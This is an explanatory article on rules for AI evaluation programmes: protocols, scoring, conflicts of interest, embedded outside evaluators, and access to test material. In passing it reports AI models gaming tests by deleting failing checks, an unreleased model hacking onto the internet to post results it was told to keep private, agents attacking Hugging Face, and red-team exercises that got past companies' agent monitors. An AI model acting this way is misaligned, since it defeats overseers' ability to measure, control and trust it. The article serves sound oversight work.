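# Rules for running AI evaluations inside organisations: who may test, who may see the data, and which runs count

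## What is an AI evaluation programme, and why does it need written rules?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The companies that develop large models run evaluations during training and before release, and government institutes and nonprofit groups run their own. An evaluation programme consists of the staff, software, test questions and rules that an organisation maintains to run these tests. Some evaluations measure useful skills such as programming, while others test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Managers rely on the results to decide whether to keep training a model, release it or add safeguards first.

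A score depends on the model and on dozens of choices by the people who ran the test, many of whom have a stake in the result. Written rules exist largely to deal with this conflict of interest. They also have to prevent tests from doing damage and keep sensitive material away from people who do not need it.

### From a question to a decision

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (whose members are nine countries and the European Union), advises outside testers to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. A more specific question is "Can this model complete harmful computer tasks from start to finish without a person's help?", which is roughly the question behind an example protocol that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published in 2024. A protocol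 is a document that fixes how testers will run, score and interpret an evaluation. METR's is old for this field, and METR called it version 0.1, but it is short enough to follow from end to end.

An evaluation programme starts with a set of tasks. METR's range from questions that take a person a minute or two to projects that take 64 to 256 hours, such as finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm that turns the network into a botnet. Testers divide the tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the model's set-up, and a held-out set, which they keep from developers and models so that they can measure performance on tasks neither has seen. The split guards against contamination, which happens when test questions or answers reach the model through its training data or during the test itself.

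The next step is elicitation, the work on prompts, tools or extra training that brings out a model's full ability before testers measure it. A model may fail a task only because nobody gave it a usable file editor, or because its safety training makes it refuse. Testers therefore often ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version without some of the refusals, filters or monitors in the released product. METR considers elicitation incomplete if another team could quickly and predictably raise the model's score on the test tasks.

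The test itself consists of runs, each of which is one attempt by one model at one task under stated settings. The Network uses "testing run" to mean the whole set of evaluations that a model goes through. Each run takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that a model told to attack a server attacks only a dummy. A harness, the software that gives the model its task and tools, records the run in a transcript, which contains all the model's outputs, its tool calls and any visible reasoning. One run per task is rarely enough, since METR found that success could vary a great deal between runs with identical prompts.

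Testers read transcripts before they trust the scores. Under METR's protocol, someone reviews every run that scored below full marks and works out why. A failure caused by a bug, a refusal or another easily fixed fault is a spurious failure, which is poor evidence about the model's limits. Testers also need to read successful runs, because models have searched for the answers online or deleted the checks they were failing. Reaching a passing score by a route the testers did not intend is called evaluation cheating. A run that meets the protocol's conditions is a valid run and counts towards the result whether the model succeeded or failed.

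Scoring turns the runs into a number. A program can check some answers, and a human expert or a second language model marks the others against a written guide. METR sorts its tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with level L running from 4^L to 4^(L+1) minutes. It averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a sum, S. The score in hours is H = 4^S / 60. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the five lowest levels, and on none above, has S = 3.34 and H of about 1.7 hours. This score is roughly the task length at which the model's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones.

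The developer then adjusts the score for whatever might make the model stronger later, such as further training, and compares it with thresholds for deciding whether to hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), use the model internally, release it, or build a stronger one. METR offered only one such threshold, a score of one hour, and called it very conservative. Below that score, METR thought it unlikely that any of those actions would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

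### Who takes part, and what they want

Inside a company, the team that tests a model is usually separate from the team that trains it, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. Some developers also bring in reviewers to challenge the testers' methods, and some separate the testers from the managers who decide on release.

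The training team wants its model to do well and be released. A high score on a coding benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) brings customers and prestige. On a test of dangerous ability, the same team has reason to hope for a low score, because a high one can mean costly safeguards, tighter security or a delay. Managers have the same incentives, but they also formally accept the remaining risk and answer for it. Testers are responsible for finding real dangers, but they work for the same employer and often face a launch deadline. The Forum keeps them apart from the final decision so that they can weigh safety without direct pressure from the project.

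Outside evaluators should be free of these interests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute says its legitimacy comes from being independent and having no conflicts of interest, including when it chooses which risks to test. But an outsider cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer provides access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR takes no payment for the work, though it accepts model access and usage credits from companies.

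METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes how this dependence affected a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four companies could have left the pilot without public notice, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships shaped this design and smaller decisions, such as how hard to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission does not show that they were wrong, but it does show that formal independence does not remove this pressure. There may also be pressure in the other direction, since a group that exists to study AI risk can benefit from an alarming result.

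### Why discretion is a problem

Testers choose the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, which runs to exclude and when to stop. Each choice usually has several sensible options. Problems arise when someone picks among them after seeing the results, or while hoping for a particular result.

A model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task one time in ten, its expected score on a single attempt is 10%. With ten independent attempts, and credit for any success, it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Both figures are accurate, but the 10% figure suits a customer who will ask once, while the 65% figure suits a risk assessor considering an attacker with time to keep trying.

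Choosing which prompt's result to report can also skew an evaluation. If five equally good prompts each measure an ability whose true level is 50%, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of four points, the highest of the five results will average about 55% and the lowest about 45%. A company that reported the highest result for coding and the lowest for hacking would make its model look better at coding and worse at hacking than it is, without faking any runs. Testers need to search for the best prompt when they want to find a model's full ability, but they then have to search on the development set and measure on the held-out set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

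Actual experiments show swings of this size and larger. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in model family, system prompt and treatment of outliers, among other things. A researcher acting in good faith could have reported only one version and claimed a human-like bias, no bias or a reversed one. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and unreported versions leave no trace in print.

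Safety tests are open to the same problem. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same items as multiple-choice and as open questions. The open format raised the score by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but lowered it by 9.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The comparison was exploratory, and Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure rather than any change in the model. The choice of scoring rule also mattered. Using a simple keyword search to detect refusals, instead of a language model as judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Even sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, can change the ranking of the leading models, according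 to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations.

A defensible choice of test format can hide a rise in dangerous ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined OpenAI's results for its model o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a version that asked for a single correct answer, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of that result alone would have thought the newer model no better. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after o3's report, so nothing here suggests that OpenAI chose the format to hide the improvement.

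Critics suspect that errors on tests for dangerous abilities mostly understate what models can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by AI Lab Watch in June 2025, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models because they do too little to elicit the models' abilities. It also argues that the companies share too little for outsiders to tell how large the underestimate is.

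Rules cannot remove all judgement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers often discover flaws in an evaluation's design only once it is under way, so it thinks preregistration (recording the plan with a verifiable date before results exist) may sometimes be undesirable.

### Three kinds of rule

Permission rules set out who may start, watch and stop a test, with which tools and on which machines. They are meant to protect people and computers outside the sandbox. Access rules cover the test questions, the transcripts and the reduced-safeguard models. They protect trade secrets, limit the spread of dangerous instructions and keep held-out questions out of training data. Evidence rules protect the final decision by setting out which runs count and what conditions the data must meet before anyone draws a strong conclusion.

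A programme can follow one kind of rule and break another. For example, an engineer with every permission can run a test safely and still discard the inconvenient runs. The kinds of rule also conflict, because access rules often exclude the people who could check the evidence. For all three kinds, a deviation is any departure from the protocol in force, deliberate or accidental, and an amendment is a dated and approved change to the protocol.

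### Protocols and safety frameworks

A protocol governs a test, and a separate document, the company's safety framework, covers what the company does about the result. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published frameworks by April 2025. In its framework, a company names the model abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Some frameworks set particular safeguards or security measures for each ability, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

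The weak point is the link between the two documents, because somebody must decide which result on which test counts as "significant help". A company that decides this only after seeing the results has kept its discretion, however strict its protocol. The AI Security Institute described specifying those results in advance as a long-term goal. METR noted that when a model crosses an early-warning threshold, it is often sensible to pause and build better tests, but this gives a developer under pressure ample opportunity to build tests that produce the answer it wants.

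### How much is public

Developers publish their frameworks, and many publish model reports (also "model cards" or "system cards") that describe test results at release, but the level of detail varies. In a review of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories in more than 90% and safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. Reed and colleagues used a checklist of 23 reporting criteria to compare three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria, including full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would prove the company's conclusion wrong. Most of the internal protocols behind such reports remain unpublished.

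Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. METR (2026) examined the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with sample size and framing problems. Between August and October, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on the pace of its progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR saw both the public and private versions of a later risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

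However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's own account, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He gave commercial sensitivity and the danger of handing other developers a roadmap as reasons. The second is a serious safety argument, but the public still has to take METR's judgement on trust.

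Neither the Network's guidance nor the Forum's report is evidence of what a particular company did in a particular test. The Network's guidance is advice to outside testers. The Forum's report describes the field as a whole, not any single company's methods, and says only that some developers may sometimes choose preregistration.

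## Who may run, watch and stop a test?

A protocol must assign at least five jobs to named people. An owner approves the plan, an operator launches the runs, a reviewer reads the transcripts, someone has the authority to stop the test, and someone receives the results. Some of these jobs exist to check others, and that check is lost when one person does both. A small team may still have little choice but to let one engineer do nearly all of them.

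### Jobs that should not go to the same person

| Job | What the person does | Conflict of interest if the same person also... |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Approves the plan and any change to it | decides on release, and so can pick a plan likely to give a welcome answer |
| Operator | Launches runs and keeps the machines working | is the only reviewer, and so judges their own mistakes |
| Reviewer | Reads transcripts and flags bugs, refusals and cheating | trained the model or has to defend its launch date |
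| Person with authority to stop | Halts a run or the whole test | answers for the deadline, or gains from ending the test at a convenient score |
| Recipient | Receives the results and acts on them | controls who else may see them |

Letting a test's owner also operate it does little harm if the plan is in writing before the first run. Letting the operator be the only reviewer is worse. An operator who forgot to install a tool will tend to read the resulting failure as a limit of the model, because they believe the tool was there, which a second reviewer would not assume.

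Authority to stop a test covers two powers: stopping it in an emergency and ending it early because the answer already looks clear. Anyone watching should be able to make an emergency stop without asking the owner, because a false alarm wastes only one run, while hesitation may result in the loss of a server. For early endings, the plan has to fix the number of runs, or a rule for stopping, before anyone sees a score. Otherwise a tester can bias the result even though every run is genuine. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts, and a tester would like to report a success rate below half. With ten runs fixed in advance, failures outnumber successes about 38% of the time. If the tester may stop after any run, and does so as soon as failures are ahead, the chance of getting the wanted result rises to about 75%. This is because the chance that failures never take the lead in ten runs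 equals the chance of an exact tie after ten, which is 252/1024, or about 25%.

Results also need more than one recipient. If they go only to the manager who wants to launch, bad results may never reach anyone else. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received the full report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so an outside organisation could compare Anthropic's conclusions with its internal reviewers' comments.

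A team that can separate only one pair of duties should probably make sure that the person who decides on release doesn't also decide which runs count. Most other mistakes leave traces in the transcripts, but a launch manager who can exclude runs may also be able to stop anyone from reading the transcripts of those runs.

### Should the people who trained a model test it?

The training team has a stake in the score and can also spoil a test without meaning to. Engineers who have seen the tasks may start choosing training data that resembles them. After months of working with the model, they may also no longer find its odd habits unusual.

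The argument for letting a model's trainers test it is that they know best how to bring out what it can do. They know which prompt formats it saw in training, which tools it has practised with and how long it needs to work on a hard problem. An outside tester with a poor harness may record a low score and pass a dangerous model as harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes a similar argument, that outside testing can complement the work of internal teams but not replace it, because those teams have deep knowledge of their systems. The Forum's members are developers with an interest in that conclusion. But the AI Security Institute, which has no such interest, wrote in an early account of its methods that it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the upper limit of a model's abilities.

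There is good reason to let trainers help with elicitation, but not to let them do the scoring. They can tune the prompts and tools on the development set, then hand the settings to the testers, who run the held-out set and interpret the results. In tests for dangerous abilities, however, the trainers are best able to raise the score but have the least reason to try. A second team can check their effort by spending a few days trying to get a higher score than the trainers' set-up on the development set.

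### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission published the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the chairs who drafted it assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Appendix 3 of the chapter sets out what signatories promise about the people who test.

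Each team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field. Signatories also promise the team enough staff, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to find and fix spurious failures. The team should have information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data and past results. It should also have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time to design, debug, run and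 analyse the tests.

Signatories also promise to use independent external evaluators alongside their own teams, with two exemptions. One applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have been through the chapter's full risk assessment. The newer model must raise no materially different route to harm and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. Any increase in its scores on quick benchmarks must be negligible or add no material risk. Signatories must allow for measurement error, but they make the comparison themselves, so if their in-house test misses an ability, they could also skip the outside test that might have found it.

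The other exemption applies when a signatory looks early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The signatory must then take the added uncertainty into account when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. At these lengths, the search and the testing together take about eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations, so a signatory that starts looking a month before launch is unlikely to get a full outside test.

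Under the Code's definition, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The company may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' express permission. This stops the company from learning the test questions by monitoring the test.

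Other terms give companies more discretion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Signatories may also run lighter tests during a model's development that need not meet Appendix 3. The appendix has no rule on who within a team may stop a run or whether operators may review their own transcripts, so a company could follow it closely and still have most of the conflicts in the table above.

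### Staff, contractors and governments

A developer's own staff can test throughout training, at low cost and with full knowledge of the system, but their employer has an interest in the results. Hiring a contractor only partly reduces this conflict of interest. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an outside firm that needs a steady flow of work from AI companies has a reason to please them. The firm may also be unable to publish its findings. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, one contract between a lab and an evaluation firm allows the lab to bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

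What a contractor adds depends on the assignment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three uses of outsiders, who can check the developer's own tests, apply different methods of their own choosing, or supply skills and labour that the developer lacks. A biologist hired to write better questions is supplying skills, and that work should not count as an independent check on the company's claims. Even repeating the company's tests is harder than it sounds, because the outsider needs a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum says such repeats often reveal errors in how the original testers ran the evaluation.

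Government institutes do not depend on developers for income, and they can use classified information about weapons or attackers. Thurnherr and colleagues list cost as the main drawback of having these institutes develop evaluations. The institutes also need developers' permission to access their models. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the American institute gained access to unreleased models from both companies in August 2024 through agreements they chose to sign. Their time for testing is also limited. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, from automated checks that take a few days to expert work that takes several weeks. Worrying results in one tier lead to testing in the next. The institute did not think the science was mature enough for an outside test to certify that a model is safe.

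### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, on its systems, but for an outside employer. The arrangement is meant to combine a staff member's knowledge with an outsider's freedom. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

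The Indian Express reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

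Later that month Anthropic reached an agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's criteria bar an evaluator from holding shares in the developer or taking funding from it.

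Anthropic keeps these terms for the highest of its three tiers of embedded evaluator. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. Under the terms in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the model internally,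 and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, a research lab, has a six-week on-site pilot to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself described the scope as narrower than METR had proposed.

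The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work, and he seems right about the reporting lines. A team that reports mainly to the people it is assessing can do little to reassure anyone else, even if its work improves the model.

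Critics focused on access to people. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, and that they cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

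The rule on quoting staff may matter more than the list of names. Under terms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumour out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that a worried employee is most likely to offer. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence on which a finding rests.

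A right to publish conclusions is therefore weaker than a right to publish the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a separate project with similar terms. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were.

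OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also allow time for the company to fix problems before a report appears, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible for a security hole, but when a finding bears on whether to release a model, a long delay could mean that the public reads the warning after the launch.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Like those inspectors, METR has a desk and a laptop, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank inspectors work for a regulator. On the published terms, Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to meeting the September pledges, but both companies still choose their own assessors.

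### What different observers can see

Watching a test is a separate job from operating it, because the operator is busy keeping the runs going. A person watching live can recognise unanticipated problems before they spread. But people tire, and an AI agent can take many actions in the time a person needs to read one. An automated monitor can keep up with every run, but it will miss behaviour that its designers did not anticipate. Reading transcripts afterwards is the best way to find cheating, wrong scores and faults that recur across many runs, but by then it is too late to prevent any damage.

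Automated monitors also have weaknesses that a capable model might find. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers tried to get past the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. One METR researcher found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a number at OpenAI. METR also advises developers to treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security, since models may begin to cover up evidence of their actions. At a minimum, then, a model being tested must not be able to edit its own transcript.

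A test can produce more transcripts than people can read afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. AI readers are still useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read first. A protocol that relies on them should also have people check a random sample of the transcripts that the AI readers passed as clean, to estimate how much they miss.

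Companies may want their own staff to watch evaluators. According to The Indian Express, one proposal during the October talks was for lab employees to observe embedded evaluators at work to prevent leaks. This is hard to reconcile with the EU Code's rule against analysing evaluators' test runs without their permission, since an employee who watches a test can learn the questions without storing anything. If a company insists on an observer, it should choose someone from security who has no part in training the model.

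### May an observer step in?

An observer needs little power beyond the ability to stop a run. If an observer gives a stuck model a hint, the result measures the model and the observer together. Even repairing a broken server during a run can give the model extra time or a second look at the task. It is cleaner to end the run, record why, fix the fault and start again. Observers should also avoid sending the model messages. Earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour, so a warning may change the behaviour the test is meant to reveal.

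Stopping a run also affects the measurement, because observers do not stop runs at random. Suppose a model succeeds in six of 20 runs of a hacking test and fails in ten, and an observer halts the other four because the model is about to reach a real computer. The success rate is 30% if the halted runs count as failures, 37.5% if they are left out, and 50% if they count as successes. The 30% figure is the most reassuring and probably the most misleading, since the observer stepped in where the model looked most dangerous. Whichever figure a report uses, it should give the number of halted runs and the reason for each.

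A developer's employee who can halt an outside evaluator's runs could introduce the same bias on purpose. The employee still needs that power, because the evaluator may be testing an unreleased model on the company's own machines. But the evaluator should have the right to repeat a halted run under safer conditions and to publish that the company stopped it.

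## Who may see the test questions, the transcripts and the model without its safeguards?

An evaluation's tasks, solutions and transcripts are sensitive, as is any non-public version of the model. Each needs its own access rule, because someone who needs one often doesn't need the others. A biologist can check whether a question is realistic without access to the model, and an engineer can usually keep the harness running without seeing the solutions.

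### Why restrict each of them?

Tasks are kept secret mainly to prevent contamination, where a model recalls an answer from training and scores higher than its ability warrants. Some tasks are also hazardous to share, because a good question about growing a virus can reveal which step is difficult. The people who write, check and run the tasks have to see them, but the training team needs only the development set.

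Fewer people need the solutions than the questions, and a leak of the solutions does more damage because a model that has seen them can copy them instead of solving the problems. A scoring program often needs only the final answer, but people and programs that review transcripts do better with the full working. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses language models to search its transcripts for cheating. It found that these models spotted unintended solutions more reliably once they were given the intended ones.

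Transcripts are the hardest to handle because they can contain the test question, the answer, the evaluator's prompts and, in a test of dangerous abilities, any harmful instructions the model wrote. But nobody can reliably tell a real failure from a spurious one without them. The developer's engineers may also need to see some, because they can recognise a fault in the connection to their model that an outsider would mistake for a limit of the model's ability. They usually need only an extract around the fault.

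An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a model with reduced safeguards could also help someone do harm. Testers who measure dangerous abilities have good reason to use a model with reduced safeguards, but those who run an ordinary coding benchmark generally don't.

### How test material leaks, and what can stop it

The simplest way to leak test questions is to publish them. Developers train models on text from the web, so if an evaluator puts an answer file in a public code repository, the next generation of models may train on it. Ordinary office software is another risk. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the research group Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, told its problem writers not to email about the problems or use the online editors Overleaf and Colab. Questions can also stay in the logs of the company whose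 model is answering them, and an engineer who later collects training data from those logs may not recognise them as a test.

Models sometimes find a shortcut during the run. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch allows models to look up papers, so this was not cheating, but it made the result less impressive. Keeping the problem secret could not have helped, because the preprint was already public.

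A model may publish material on its own. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model was told to keep its benchmark results private, but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Evaluators commonly put a marker string, or "canary", which is a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. An outsider can also ask a finished model to complete the string. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, though perhaps only a web page about the benchmark. Failure is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, because people who paste a question into a forum, translate it or post a screenshot usually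 omit the marker. Filtering also depends on developers searching for the marker.

Developers can instead filter by content, removing any training document that shares long runs of words with a test question. This catches copies that have lost their marker but misses paraphrases. The developer also normally needs the questions to make the comparison, which is a problem for an evaluator trying to keep them secret from the developer. The evaluator could supply hashes (coded fingerprints) of short word sequences instead, which are enough to find copies but much harder to turn back into questions.

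To prevent leaks during a run, CAISI now keeps its coding evaluations fully offline, but in cybersecurity evaluations it lets models install software packages and visit approved sites. It also suggests removing files that reveal the solution, such as a project's stored edit history, and sharing written solutions only on request. Real attackers have internet access, so an offline test may understate what a model could do for them.

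### Three ways to divide the tasks

Tiered access means sorting tasks by how much secrecy they need, then deciding who may hold each group and how they may use it. METR's example programme makes the basic division between development tasks and held-out ones. According to METR's *Resources*, METR wrote most of its tasks from scratch so that models would not have memorised them. To measure how much elicitation improved a model, it put together a separate set of new tasks, because its engineers might already have fitted their tools to the old ones. An evaluator's own staff can therefore make a set of tasks less reliable as a test, even if nothing leaks to a developer.

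ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles, divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone may use the public tasks for research and development. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models for its official leaderboard, and the private set to rank competition entries. Only a few trusted parties can access the private set. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 400 public training tasks and 120 tasks in each of the other two sets.

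The middle set is only "semi-private" because ARC Prize sends it to other companies' servers. Most commercial models run on computers that the developer controls, and a model has to receive a puzzle in readable form to solve it, so encrypting the puzzle in transit does not hide it from the developer. ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree to retain no data, and it still expects that some tasks may leak over time. A company that kept the questions would be in breach of contract, but an evaluator generally can't search the company's servers to check. An evaluator that keeps a set on its own machines does not have to rely on such a promise. It then needs the model's weights to run the test, though, and few developers will hand over those of their best model.

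Because of this rule, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In June 2026 Anthropic had required all users of the model to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. In July ARC Prize published scores on its semi-private test questions for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, including 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

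A developer should learn little from a submission beyond its score. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback. Donors, some of which are AI labs, get no privileged access to either closed set. When ARC Prize decides to verify an open-source entry, it inspects the code, swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the program itself. It keeps web search off in its own tests because a model's search query could expose a task online.

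NIST launched a blind testing programme in July 2026, in which developers submit models to be tested on data they have not seen. NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and receive measurements of how leading models perform on their problem. Model providers learn how their models score and compare with others. NIST publishes the name of the dataset, the task, the model, the metric, the scores and their uncertainty.

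Both sides have to trust NIST, which promises in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* to protect their data and models as controlled unclassified information, meaning government-held material that is not secret but still needs safeguarding. The *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The programme is voluntary and began with results from a single model. None of these tests measures a dangerous ability, so for now the programme is more useful as an example of a neutral party holding both sides' material than as a source of safety evidence.

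### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its model o3 and claimed it had solved 25% of the problems, when the best previous score was 2%. The economist Paul Romer writes in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that many people found this unbelievable. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking the company for supporting the benchmark. The LessWrong post then pointed out what the line omitted. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying for their work, and the post's author had heard second-hand that the company had the problems and the answers.

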